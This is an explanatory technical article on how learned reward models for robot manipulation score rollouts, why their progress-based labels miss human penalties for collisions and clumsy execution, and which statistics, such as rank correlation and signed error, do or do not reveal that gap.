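# Measuring the gap between human penalties for unsafe or poor robot behaviour and reward model scores

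## How reward models score a robot's behaviour

A reward model is a learned model that scores a robot's attempt at a task from a video of the attempt and the written instruction. Without one, a person has to score every attempt or write a scoring formula for each new task. Since 2025, several research groups have released reward models meant to work across many robots and household tasks. Their scores only partly agree with human judgments. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three such models with human evaluators and found that the models gave high scores to unsafe contact and clumsy execution that people penalised. Measuring that difference requires knowing what the score represents, which depends mostly on where the training labels came from.

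A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A rollout is one recorded attempt by a robot at one task. A vision-language model (VLM) is a general model that takes images and text and answers in text, and most recent reward models are built from one. Developers use reward model scores to evaluate policies without human graders, and to train them by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They also use the scores while a robot is running. The policy proposes several actions, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted result scores best.

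Tian and colleagues define a reward model as a function R(o₁…o_T; c) that takes the T frames of a video and the instruction c and returns one number per frame. Their definition allows that number to reflect progress, execution quality and safety together. In practice, the well-known models return a progress score, which measures how far the robot got with the task, regardless of what happened along the way.

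Take an invented task, "put the mug on the shelf", with a vase standing near the arm's path, and four rollouts of it:

- A: the arm puts the mug on the shelf and touches nothing else.
- B: the arm puts the mug on the shelf but strikes the vase on the way.
- C: the arm lifts the mug, stops short of the shelf and touches nothing else.
- D: the arm drops the mug halfway, and the mug ends up lying on the counter.

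Most people would rank A above B, and many would also have a preference between C and D. A useful check for each family of reward models is whether anything in its labels could produce the same ranking.

### Demonstrations and altered copies of them

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses about five human demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus roughly 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of data from many robotics labs. It assumes that every demonstration is a high-quality success and labels each frame by elapsed time, without human scoring. Frame t of a video with T frames gets the value t/T, so the labels rise in equal steps to 1 on the last frame.

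A model with only these labels to learn from could do well by giving a rising score to every video. Zhang and colleagues therefore also pair videos with the wrong instruction and set the label to zero throughout. With R for the model's output, z for the instruction and o′ for a video of some other task, this part of the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is:

```
L_progress = Σ_{t=1..T} ( R(o_1..o_t, z) − t/T )²  +  Σ_{t=1..T} R(o'_1..o'_t, z)²
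```

A further alteration gives the method its name. The authors cut a demonstration at a random frame i, then append the k frames before it in reverse order, with labels that fall again:

```
L_rewind = Σ_{t=1..i} ( R(o_1..o_t, z) − t/T )²
         + Σ_{t=1..k} ( R(o_1..o_i, o_{i−1}..o_{i−t}, z) − (i−t)/T )²
```

Suppose a demonstration of the mug task lasts 20 frames, and we cut it at frame 12 and rewind five. The labels climb to 0.60, then step down through 0.55 and 0.50 until they reach 0.35. On screen the gripper takes hold of the mug, lifts it and puts it back, which looks roughly like a failed grasp or a drop. (Tian and colleagues print a shorter version of the loss, in which every altered video has the label zero. In the original only the mismatched videos do.)

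Training on rewound videos therefore partly covers rollout D. It teaches the model to reduce its score as the mug moves away from the shelf, although in a rewound video the gripper lowers the mug rather than dropping it.

Rollout B gets no penalty for hitting the vase. Suppose A and B both entered the training set as successes, A with 20 frames and B with 25 because the knock slowed the arm. The last frame of each is then labelled 1 (20/20 and 25/25). If the arm hits the vase at frame 15, the label there is 0.60 and the next is 0.64, a rise of 1/25 like every other rise in the video. Summing the labels over the whole video makes matters slightly worse, because t/T summed over T frames is (T + 1)/2, which gives 10.5 for A and 13 for B. Rewinding the videos does not help, because a clean demonstration contains no collision in either direction, and B in reverse would show the vase righting itself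 while the labels fall.

These are facts about the labels, and a trained network's scores can differ from them. A model might score B low simply because it looks unlike most demonstrations, but the loss does not ensure this. Tian and colleagues raise the related objection that altered successes cannot replace the failures that arise when a policy's own errors affect its next actions.

### A general VLM with a prompt

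*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, November 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which scores videos without training a reward model. GVL samples 30 frames from a video and asks a general vision language model (VLM), originally Gemini 1.5 Pro, what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the VLM tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed, so GVL shuffles the frames and tells the VLM only which one came first. Researchers still use GVL as a baseline, with newer VLMs.

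With no training labels, the scores depend on the VLM's general training and the prompt. The VLM could in principle penalise a broken vase, because its general training included plenty of material about them. But Ma and colleagues' prompt covers only task completion. It assigns the role of an expert roboticist, sets a scale "where 100 corresponds to full task completion", fixes the first frame at 0, and requests a description and a percentage for every other frame. The correct answer for the last frame of B, with the mug on the shelf, is therefore 100, with no deduction for the vase. Users can add worked examples to the prompt, but for expert videos the percentages in them also follow t/T, Ma and colleagues' definition of a frame's value.

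Shuffling the frames also makes a knock harder to detect. The knock happens between frames, so a VLM that scores still images in random order can only infer it from its effects. A vase that falls over is visible in every later frame, but one that rocks and settles may leave no evidence.

TOPReward, a 2026 successor, drops the percentages. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that TOPReward still prompts a VLM with a question about task completion, but uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

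Prompted VLMs can also misjudge whether a task was completed. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google trained on robot data, gave full marks to an arm that had slumped beside a closed drawer. This is over-reward, a score higher than human judgment of the rollout warrants, but it comes from a mistake about the outcome. Measuring missing penalties requires separating such mistakes from cases like B, where the model has the outcome right.

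### VLMs fine-tuned on progress labels

The strongest reward models since late 2025 have been VLMs trained further on robot videos. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improves on elapsed time as a measure of progress by having annotators mark keyframes in successful demonstrations. For the mug, these might be the start, the grasp, the lift, the arrival at the shelf and the release. The method then samples the same number of states from each stretch between keyframes, numbers them from 0 to M, and labels state i with progress i/M, so a slow grasp and a quick lift count equally. The last state still gets M/M = 1 in both A and B. Keyframes mark completed steps, and annotators have no way to mark an event that should not have happened.

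The model learns from pairs of states. For each pair it predicts a "hop", which expresses a step forward as a fraction of the distance still to go and a step back as a fraction of the distance already covered. Moving from 0.50 to 0.75 progress is a hop of +0.5, and slipping from 0.75 to 0.50 is a hop of −1/3. To score a new rollout, the system averages three estimates of progress: one accumulated from hops between frames, one measured from the starting image, and one measured back from an image of the goal. The training set holds 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video. To adapt the model to a new task, Tan and colleagues fine-tune it on a single demonstration, using the squared error of the predicted hops as the loss.

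Negative hops work as penalties for some errors. Tan and colleagues plot one real rollout in which the score drops sharply at wrong insertions and misalignments, much like a reference curve from human annotations. This single example shows that a progress score can react to poor execution, but the errors in it are errors of position, which leave the object further from where it should be. But when the arm strikes the vase, the mug is exactly as far from the shelf as it was before, so the correct hop across the collision is zero or slightly positive.

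An optional safeguard in the same system comes closer to penalising B. The progress estimates from the start and from the goal tend to diverge in scenes unlike the training data. When they do, the system gives the new estimate less weight and holds the old progress value. A toppled vase could well trigger this safeguard. The score would then stall for some frames and resume rising once the estimates agreed, so B would receive its credit late but lose none of it.

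Lee and colleagues score the whole rollout once, using a written rubric with a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement or several requirements, a 4 means a single minor requirement was missed, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The rubric's heading includes the words "judge only the final state". B therefore earns a 5, because the mug is on the shelf and the instruction mentions nothing else. C earns a 2 or a 3. D earns a 1 or a 2 because the mug is back on the counter. If the arm had picked the mug up again and shelved it, the drop would not have lowered the score.

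The rubric does cover one aspect of execution quality. Small errors of placement or orientation can count as a missed minor requirement, which may lower the score. Retries and jerky motion are not visible in the final state. The prompt for the automatic check of the labels is a little broader, since it mentions the robot's actions during the task as well as the final state. It also includes an instruction to ignore objects not needed for the task. This instruction is meant to stop clutter from invalidating a label and is unrelated to damage, but the vase is one of those objects.

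Lee and colleagues also had to find low scores somewhere. Open X-Embodiment consists overwhelmingly of successes, and every demonstration they take from it gets a 5. They manufacture failures from the same videos in two ways:

- Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, or a complete failure at cleaning the pot. A VLM describes the video, language models plan and write instructions that would deserve scores from 1 to 4, and a VLM checks the result.
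- Clipping keeps the instruction and cuts the video short.

Changing rollout A's instruction to "put the mug in the sink" makes A a failure or a partial success. Removing the second half of A makes it roughly resemble C. Neither operation puts a vase in the arm's way. The robot moves as competently in every manufactured failure as it did in the original success, because the footage is the same. In this part of the data, smooth and careful motion appears with every score from 1 to 5, so the way the arm moves is almost useless for predicting the label.

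The remaining data comes from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run policies on real robots and mark the results from 0 to 100. It supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, about one in six. Lee and colleagues convert the marks to the five-point scale. If an evaluator took points off for a rough success, the labels would include that penalty, although the authors describe the marks as progress scores.

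One RoboReward ablation suggests that manufactured failures have little to do with the failures of real policies. Training the smaller RoboReward model without any manufactured examples raises its average error on the full test set from 0.85 to 1.45 points. On the RoboArena part of the test, where people scored the rollouts, the error barely changes, from 0.81 to 0.80. Manufactured failures clearly help on the full test set, which covers many robots and scenes and contains more failures manufactured the same way. They made no visible difference on the human-scored rollouts, at least for a model already trained on RoboArena's own examples.

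*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) objects to scoring progress alone. It keeps RoboReward's videos and adds comparisons, in which a larger VLM, the teacher, picks the better of two rollouts of the same task or declares a tie. It also adds questions about what a video shows, with scores and comparisons for the answers. In the resulting training data, the comparisons contradict the 1-to-5 scores for 20.15% of pairs. The comparisons may capture something that progress scores leave out, or some labels may just be noisy, and the percentage can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper then changes the scores as little as possible so that no winner scores lower than the loser. Equal scores are allowed, so if the teacher prefers A to B and both have a 5, both keep it and only the comparison data records the preference.

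### Robometer's comparisons and its failure data

Comparisons also carry much of the weight in Robometer, the model with the most room for a penalty. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, fine-tune a VLM with 4 billion parameters on just over a million recordings, and add up three losses:

```
L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ
```

The progress loss again uses t/T as the label for demonstrations, divided into ten bins. If operators let the recording run on after finishing the task, the end point is set earlier. The success loss uses the label 0 for every frame before the end and 1 at the end. Neither loss separates A from B. For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and one instruction and returns a probability p that the first video does better. The loss is −log p if the first video is better and −log(1 − p) otherwise. This formula doesn't depend on time or completion,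 so a model could learn to penalise collisions if it were given enough pairs in which a clean success is ranked above a success with a collision.

Whether Robometer does so depends on which videos are paired. Liang and colleagues pair a demonstration with its own rewound copy, a video of the right task with a video of another task, or one attempt at a task with another that differs in outcome or progress. A and B are both successes with a final progress of 1, so these rules never pair them. The rules never pair C and D either if, like most failures in the data, they have no progress label. RoboArena is again the exception, since two of its rollouts can form a pair whenever their human marks differ.

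The same-task pairs draw on seven collections with about 140,000 recordings, including successes. Nearly three quarters of these come from simulators, mainly from FAILSafe and RACER. A small set of simulated failures comes from adding random noise to the actions of successful demonstrations until they fail. SOAR and AutoEval contain recordings of real robots running without supervision, with automatic success labels that are somewhat unreliable. Rough motion occurs in the data, especially in the simulated runs with added noise, but there it accompanies a failed task. These pairs therefore cannot separate a penalty for jerky motion from one for failure.

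According to the paper, these pairs rank rollouts by execution quality, with a middle label, "suboptimal", between success and failure. Its example, which is close to D, shows a robot carrying a marker towards a pen holder and dropping it. Robometer's score climbs and then falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. A rough success could in principle also be labelled "suboptimal". But the prompt with every training pair is about "which one makes more progress towards the task", and by that standard A and B tie.

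The comparisons make Robometer much better at telling success from failure. On videos from scenes outside the training data, a version trained with only the progress loss gave successes a final score just 0.08 higher than failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the preference loss raised the difference to 0.24, and adding the failure data raised it to 0.32. The 0.08 result is evidence against t/T labels in general, because the same version followed the order of frames in successful videos almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.93, and still barely separated successes from failures. A and B are harder to tell apart because they share an outcome.

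Reward models may also miss some collisions because they sample frames. Robometer uses eight frames at a time, always including the first and the current one, so its score for a finished rollout depends on eight images spread across the whole video. A brief knock can happen between two of these frames. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists this coarseness among the field's main limitations, noting that such models may miss, for example, slight object motion, unstable grasping and early contact failure.

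Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces and that its pre-training does not cover safety-critical states. They propose a separate safety output that would learn from safety labels. Such labels are easy to produce in a simulator, where a program can read contact as a variable and a programmer can write a penalty for it directly into the reward. For real video, people have to provide the labels. In the survey, Zhang and colleagues say that human annotators catch things timestamps do not record, including grasp stability and acceptable contact, but they also describe dense annotation by hand as costly, subjective and hard to scale.

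## What counts as a human penalty

Most people who watch a robot hit a vase on its way to the shelf will think less of the attempt. The human penalty for the knock is how much less: the difference between their rating of that rollout and their rating of a similar one without the knock. With H for the average rating and f for the flaw:

```
human penalty for f = H(rollout without f) − H(similar rollout with f)
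```

Suppose raters give 95 out of 100 to rollout A, the clean success from the mug example, and 70 to rollout B, which also shelves the mug but strikes the vase. The human penalty for striking the vase is then 25 points. The reward model's penalty is calculated the same way from its own scores, so it is zero if A and B both score 100.

A rollout can score low without being penalised. Rollout C, which stops short of the shelf and touches nothing, might get 40, far below B's 70, but it loses no points for contact. A model that gives B a 70 may not be penalising the knock either, since it might also give A a 70.

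Real robots rarely produce two rollouts that differ in only one respect. In the earlier example, the knock also slowed the arm, so some of the 25 points may be for slowness. If the knock had made the gripper drop the mug, the difference would also include the penalty for failing the task. Comparing only rollouts with the same outcome removes that penalty. Simulators can produce closer matches. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) pushed or shook a simulated robot during some rollouts, or opened its gripper too early. An undisturbed run from the same starting point would be a close match, although *RoboGrade* used these rollouts to select training data, not to collect ratings.

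Failure labels are a poor substitute for a penalty because datasets define failure differently. Navasardyan and colleagues drew on 23 sources and found that an attempt is successful in some if it reaches the goal and in others if it contains no anomaly. In AgiBot World 2026, a collision can be labelled an error even when the robot goes on to finish. REBOOT, a dataset of assembly tasks, puts attempts in which the robot recovered from an error in the same group as failures. Rollout B could therefore be a success in one dataset and an error in another, and neither label gives the size of the penalty.

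Safety labels have a similar limitation. For *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers watched 240 videos, each with a safety requirement specific to its task, and marked every rollout safe or unsafe. These labels do not record severity, so a rollout in which a vase rocks and one in which it shatters could both be marked unsafe. A robot can also break a requirement to keep its distance without touching anything. Someone who marks a rollout unsafe may still prefer it to a safe one that failed, so the label does not show how people rate the whole attempt.

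### Unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts

Unsafe contact is unintended or excessive physical contact that harms, or could harm, a person, an object or the robot. The force of a contact may not match its visible effects. A gripper that gently brushes a full glass may spill the drink, while a hard blow to a bolted shelf may strain the robot's arm without moving anything. Raters who judge by what they see will penalise the spill but may ignore the blow.

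Written scales often favour visible effects too. Navasardyan and colleagues count collisions, spills and damage as harm, and grade severity by the effects. The rubric in *FreeAct* (2026) rates unnecessary contact on a separate scale from 0 to 4, where a 3 means slight, brief scraping or near-contact with no visible movement. The blow to the shelf only partly fits that description, because it moved nothing but was not slight.

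Some tasks also require contact. A robot cannot insert a peg without pressing it against the sides of the hole. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an insertion that keeps the peg aligned with one that pushes the box out of position. In both, the robot touches the box and the peg ends up in the hole, so counting contacts would miss the flaw, which is that the box moved. If nothing breaks and nobody is at risk, moving the box is poor execution rather than unsafe contact.

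Poor execution covers drops, retries, jerky motion and sloppy placement, whether or not the robot completes the task. Often it causes no harm, and raters may be penalising incompetence, wasted time or the risk of a worse result another time. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the last in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. When the task was to move one object near another, a success could get the lowest grade if the object ended up in the wrong orientation. Their reason was that an open bottle of water could spill. The penalty is for possible harm, so the same orientation would matter much less for a sponge.

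A shortcut is a rollout that looks complete but isn't. For example, the robot might leave the mug on the counter in front of the shelf, where it appears from the camera's angle to be on the shelf. A person who notices will mark the rollout as a failure. If a reward model gives it 100, that score is wrong about the outcome, like the full marks a VLM gave to the arm slumped beside a closed drawer. Counting such errors as missing penalties would inflate any estimate of how much the model under-penalises contact.

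Lucky successes are harder to classify. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, describe a policy called Octo that slowly lowered its arm onto the workbench and succeeded because the target object happened to be in the way. A rater who judges only this attempt has little to object to, but one who is thinking about the policy's next attempt has good reason to mark it down. Valle and colleagues also saw successes that seemed due to chance. Separately, they found 79 simulated episodes that contained no achievement to grade but that an automatic check had wrongly passed, for example because the object was already at its destination when the scene was set up.

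### RoboArena's score, preference and written reason

The human scores in RoboReward's training data come from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators at seven universities ran two policies back to back on a real robot arm, without knowing which policies they were. They chose the scene and the task, but had to match the starting conditions closely within each pair of rollouts. They then scored each rollout from 0 to 100, chose the policy they preferred and explained the choice in writing.

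The score is meant to be proportional to the maximum progress the policy achieved, which cannot fall during a rollout. Rollout B therefore gets 100, the same as A, however hard the arm hits the vase. Rollout D, in which the mug falls halfway, keeps the credit it earned before the drop. An evaluator who follows the definition gives no penalty for either the knock or the drop itself.

Evaluators may not always follow the scoring definition, and Atreya and colleagues call the scores rough estimates. The scores that RoboReward learns from can include a penalty for a rough success only where an evaluator departed from that definition.

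The preference has no such restriction, because evaluators decide for themselves what makes one policy better. In 11% of the paired evaluations, the evaluator preferred the rollout with the lower score, or preferred one rollout despite scoring both equally. This is good evidence that people care about things the progress score omits. However, the 11% is not an estimate of how often they penalise flaws, because those preferences can have any cause, and because a penalty for one rollout's clumsiness would not show up in the comparison if the preferred rollout also made more progress.

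A single preference also gives only the direction of a penalty. Suppose rollouts A and B both put a mug on a shelf and differ only in that B knocks a vase. If an evaluator prefers A, the penalty for the knock is greater than zero but could be tiny. Comparing B with a rollout C, which leaves the mug short of the shelf but doesn't touch the vase, would narrow it down. If the evaluator prefers C to B, the penalty for the knock must exceed the value of finishing the task. RoboArena's pairs are not designed for such comparisons, since they contain whatever the two policies happened to do.

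The written reasons can connect a preference to a particular flaw. Atreya and colleagues print seven for pairs with equal scores:

- In one pair, both policies completed the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that did so on its first try. The other had dropped a mouse too early and picked it up again.
- Another evaluator marked down "sluggish movements".
- A third preferred the policy that returned to its starting pose after releasing a cup, because the other kept grabbing the cup again.
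- The remaining four mention a more natural placement, more decisive motion, a more direct approach to a drawer and a cloth placed closer to its target.

These reasons are mostly about poor execution, and none mentions a collision, but seven examples are too few to show that collisions are rare or unimportant. A language model's summary of the evaluations of one policy, π0-FAST-DROID, lists colliding with cabinets or shelving among its common failures. Screening probably also reduces serious collisions. A trained evaluator, ready to intervene, tests every new policy before other evaluators receive it, and only policies that pass join the pool.

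When a written reason doesn't mention a fault, the omission is hard to interpret. An evaluator who explains that one policy finished the task and the other did not has no need to add that the losing policy also bumped the table.

### Grades from experts

Expert grading with a rubric makes execution quality part of the rating. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eval-Actions*, asked ten experts to watch videos of real robots and grade each rollout with a whole number from 1 to 10. The experts knew the task and whether the robot had succeeded, but did not use the identity of the policy. They based the grade on task completion, smoothness of motion, visible collision-related events and efficiency. The final grade is the average of the ten experts' grades.

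If A gets a 9 and B a 7, the two-point difference can include a penalty for the knock, which RoboArena's progress score excludes by definition. But the grade combines all four criteria, so a knock that slows the arm and makes it jerk can lower the grade for collision, smoothness and efficiency at once. Even a separate mark for "collision-related events" would mix unsafe contact with poor execution, because the category covers dropped objects as well as unintended contacts and abnormal interactions. Liu and colleagues state that this criterion is evidence about execution quality and not a complete safety certification.

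In ambiguous cases, the experts considered task completion first and then adjusted the grade for the other criteria. The penalty for the same damage can therefore depend on whether the robot completed the task. A failed attempt already graded 2 can lose only one more point for a broken vase, while a successful attempt graded 9 could lose up to eight. A small penalty among failed attempts may therefore reflect the scale's lower limit rather than the raters' indifference to the damage.

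A second set of labels in the same work contains an explicit factor for collisions. Experts ranked small batches of videos, and the researchers fitted a formula to those rankings. Each indicator sᵢ, such as smoothness or speed, has a weight wᵢ, and a violation divides the indicators it applies to:

```
S_raw = Σ w_i · s'_i / Σ w_i        where s'_i = s_i / η_i

η_i = 1                  no violation
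      λ_coll             collision-related event
      λ_fail             task failure
      λ_coll · λ_fail    both
```

A search procedure adjusts the weights and the two λ factors until the formula's ranking is as close as possible to the experts' ranking. A linear conversion then puts the result on the 1-to-10 scale. The fitted factors separate the effect of a collision from that of a failure, which a single expert grade cannot do, but this separation depends on the formula. If λ_coll were 1.25 and applied to every indicator, a rollout with a raw score of 0.80 would drop to 0.64, and one with 0.40 would drop to 0.32. The better rollout loses twice as much because the formula divides instead of subtracting, and the experts may not penalise collisions that way.

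Valle and colleagues used coarser grades but much more specific rules. Two engineers sorted 908 simulated successes into high, medium and low quality, and a third settled their disagreements. The successes came from three VLAs on four tasks. Each task had its own criteria, and these treat collisions quite differently:

| Task | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
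| Move one object near another | No collisions | At most one, with surrounding objects | Repeated collisions |
| Put one object in another | No collisions | Slight collisions | Major collisions |
| Put one object on another | Not mentioned | Slight collisions | Not mentioned |

If raters grade only successes, a lower grade cannot be a deduction for failing the task, so A and B are directly comparable. However, this excludes C and D, and with them any evidence about how people judge unsafe contact during a failed attempt.

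The criteria also fix much of the penalty in advance. For "move near", one collision lowers an otherwise perfect rollout from high to medium. If the rollout is already medium because the robot paused, the same collision does not lower the grade, since medium quality allows for one. The rule also counts collisions regardless of severity. Read literally, it permits a medium grade after one collision that breaks a vase, but suggests a low grade after two light collisions. The criteria for putting one object in another avoid this problem by distinguishing slight from major collisions, but the engineers must decide where the boundary lies.

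What a low grade means depends on the task's criteria. On the "pick up" task, the engineers gave a low grade to 84 of the 161 successes by the policy π0. This is strong evidence of poor execution but no evidence about collisions, because the criteria for that task concern hesitation, drops, failed attempts and stability. On "move near", 35 of π0's 60 successes got a low grade, but the cause could be repeated collisions, drops or a change in the object's orientation, and the grade alone does not show which.

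### What changes when the instructions name collisions

Raters can penalise a knock only if they notice it. Navasardyan and colleagues found that annotators sometimes overlooked brief harmful events when they compared two videos as a whole. An average penalty from open-ended ratings therefore depends on both how many raters noticed the flaw and how much it mattered to those who did. If 40% of raters notice the knock and each takes off 20 points, the average penalty is 8. If a warning to watch for collisions raises the share to 90%, the average rises to 18, although nobody's view of collisions has changed.

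Raters' views may also change, because a rubric that lists collisions implies that collisions ought to count. Liu and colleagues' experts received that guidance but could still decide how much to deduct, whereas the criteria given to Valle and colleagues' engineers partly determined the deduction, at least where they mentioned collisions. The engineers' grades are useful for finding rollouts that break a stated rule, but they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary user would mind.

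Jangir and colleagues come closer to that user by recruiting crowdworkers, who watched two simulated attempts side by side, described each one, and then chose the better performance or a tie. The question included no criteria. Writing the descriptions first probably made the workers more attentive, but it did not direct them to collisions. To qualify, they had to judge at least eight of ten practice pairs correctly, but those pairs had obvious differences in performance, so passing did not guarantee that a worker would notice a brief knock.

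The same study also used a VLM as a judge, with different instructions. The VLM had to lower the progress score if the robot severely damaged other objects, and ignore minor disturbance. If the vase rocked and settled, a VLM following these instructions would deduct nothing, but a crowdworker could prefer the other robot because of the rocking. They could therefore disagree about this rollout only because their instructions differed. Researchers can attribute a missing penalty to a model only if the model and the human raters were given the same question.

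Separate scales for contact, such as the one in *FreeAct*, let raters judge a knock without slowness or an unfinished task affecting the contact score. But a contact score of 1 out of 4 describes how bad the contact was and doesn't show how many points it should take off the rollout's overall rating. Finding that deduction still requires overall ratings of the same rollout and of a similar one without the knock.

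Researchers could collect both by asking for the overall rating before asking about contact, so that the second question would not influence the rating. The answers about contact would then distinguish raters who saw the arm hit the vase and did not mind from those who did not see it.

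## Statistics for comparing human judgments with model scores

Suppose a panel of people and a reward model both score the four mug rollouts from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| Rollout | What happened | People | Model | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mug on the shelf, nothing else touched | 95 | 92 | −3 |
| B | Mug on the shelf, vase struck on the way | 55 | 90 | +35 |
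| C | Arm stops short of the shelf, touches nothing else | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| D | Mug dropped halfway | 10 | 45 | +35 |

People take 40 points off for hitting the vase, and the model takes off 2. Some common measures of agreement would still give this model a perfect score, because it ranks the four rollouts in the same order as people do. Whether a study finds a missing penalty can therefore depend on which statistic it reports.

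### Does the score rise with time?

Ma and colleagues wanted to test GVL on hundreds of tasks without training a policy for each one. Earlier work had mostly relied on looking at a few expert videos and judging whether the score rose smoothly. Value-order correlation (VOC) turns that check into a number. If v_t is the model's score for frame t of a video with T frames, then:

```
VOC = rank correlation between (v_1, ..., v_T) and (1, ..., T)
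```

VOC runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that every frame scores higher than the one before. An expert should get steadily closer to the goal, so a low VOC on expert videos suggests that the model cannot track progress on the task.

VOC avoids the expense of collecting human ratings, but without them it cannot measure a human penalty. It can even favour the worse model when a rollout is flawed. Suppose two models score five frames from rollout B, with the knock just before the fourth. A model that does not penalise the knock might give 10, 30, 55, 75 and 90, for a VOC of 1. If the other model subtracts 40 points from each score after the knock, it gives 10, 30, 55, 35 and 50, for a VOC of 0.7. Tian and colleagues raise a similar objection, using the example of a robot that makes steady progress but topples a bowl on the way.

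Many studies avoid this problem by leaving such videos out. *OpenGVL* (2025), a public benchmark built on VOC, samples its videos from expert demonstrations. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on clean successes and uses separate measures to check whether the score drops and rebounds around a retry. This is reasonable, but a high VOC on clean videos gives no evidence of how a model scores collisions.

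Ma and colleagues also use VOC to find poor demonstrations with a model they trust. When a demonstration includes retries, later frames look like earlier ones, so the scores stop rising steadily and VOC falls. A low VOC can therefore flag some poor execution, but it is less likely to flag a knock that leaves the mug on course.

*RoboValue* (2026) plays a successful video forwards and then backwards, and averages two rank correlations, one measuring how consistently the score rises in the first half and the other how consistently it falls in the second. A model that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its average is 0. The test exposes this shortcut but, like ReWiND's rewound videos, includes no collisions.

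*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the frame number with a target curve that falls during annotated mistakes, such as empty grasps and drops. A model then gets credit for lowering its score at the right moment. But after a mistake, the target climbs back towards the level set for the end of that stage of the task. A rollout with a drop and a recovery therefore ends at the same value as one without a drop, so the target includes no lasting penalty for the mistake.

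### Agreement about order

Preference-ordering accuracy compares whole rollouts. For each task c, take every pair of rollouts with different human scores, and count how often the model ranks the pair the same way. With h for the human score and m for the model's, Tian and colleagues' definition amounts to:

```
P_c = { (i, j) : i < j and h_i ≠ h_j }

accuracy = Σ_c (pairs in P_c where sign(m_i − m_j) = sign(h_i − h_j)) / Σ_c |P_c|
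```

The mug rollouts form six pairs. The model ranks all six correctly, so its accuracy is 1, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Tasks with more rollouts have more influence on the total, because a task with six rollouts contributes up to 15 pairs and a task with two contributes at most one.

Spearman correlation, written ρ, compares the two rankings as a whole. If dᵢ is the difference between a rollout's rank among the human scores and its rank among the model's, and no scores are tied, then:

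```
ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / ( n (n² − 1) )
```

Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they would occupy, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. For the mug rollouts, every rank difference dᵢ is 0, so ρ is 1.

Both measures can detect a missing penalty only if that penalty changes the order of the attempts. If people gave B a 35, placing it below C, the clean but unfinished attempt, the model would have one of six pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 0.83 and a ρ of 0.80. But people can take anything from 1 to 54 points off B without changing its place between A and C, and neither measure changes within that range. Similarly, model scores of 92 for A and 91.9 for B give the same results as 92 and 62, since B stays above C's 60 in both cases.

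Ranks cannot show over-reward because they discard the level of each score. A model that gave the four rollouts 99, 98, 97 and 96 would also have perfect accuracy and a perfect ρ, despite giving a dropped mug almost full marks. Zhang and colleagues make the related point in their survey that a model can succeed at picking the best of several attempts even if its scores have no absolute meaning, so such results are not evidence of calibration.

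Spearman figures also depend on which rollouts go into one ranking. Take another invented case, with three rollouts of an easy task and three of a hard one:

| Task | People | Model | ρ within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95, 90, 85 | 85, 90, 95 | −1 |
| Hard | 30, 25, 20 | 20, 25, 30 | −1 |

The model reverses the order of the rollouts within both tasks, but pooling all six gives a ρ of +0.54 because the model correctly scores rollouts of the easy task higher. In *BOT-Scale*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both pooled correlations and averages over tasks, and warn that the two are not directly comparable. They also found that Robometer and RoboJev, a model that predicts the probability of success, barely distinguished one success from another, and that their pooled correlations mostly reflected the difference between successes and failures.

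If a model gives every rollout the same score, ρ is undefined, because the model's ranks do not vary and the general formula divides by zero. This happened with Qwen3-VL, a general VLM, and Genua and colleagues left the value blank. The blank means that the model scored all the rollouts the same, not that data are missing.

Leaving undefined correlations out of an average can make a model look better than it is. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, showed this for automatic scores of machine translation, using Kendall's τ, a correlation based on counting pairs. They sorted one system's scores into a few coarse buckets. Some difficult groups of translations then had identical scores and dropped out of the average, which rose substantially. *RoboValue* avoids this by counting a half-video with constant scores as 0. That works for progress, which should change, but when people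 also score a set of rollouts equally, a 0 would penalize a model for agreeing with them.

### Distance from the human score

Mean absolute error and mean signed error keep the levels that ranks discard:

```
mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |m_i − h_i|
mean signed error   = (1/N) Σ (m_i − h_i)
```

For the mug rollouts, the mean absolute error is (3 + 35 + 20 + 35)/4 = 23.25 points, and the mean signed error is (−3 + 35 + 20 + 35)/4 = +21.75. The two are close because the model scored three rollouts too high and the fourth only 3 points too low. The signed error shows the over-reward that both rank measures did not detect, but it doesn't show which rollouts caused it.

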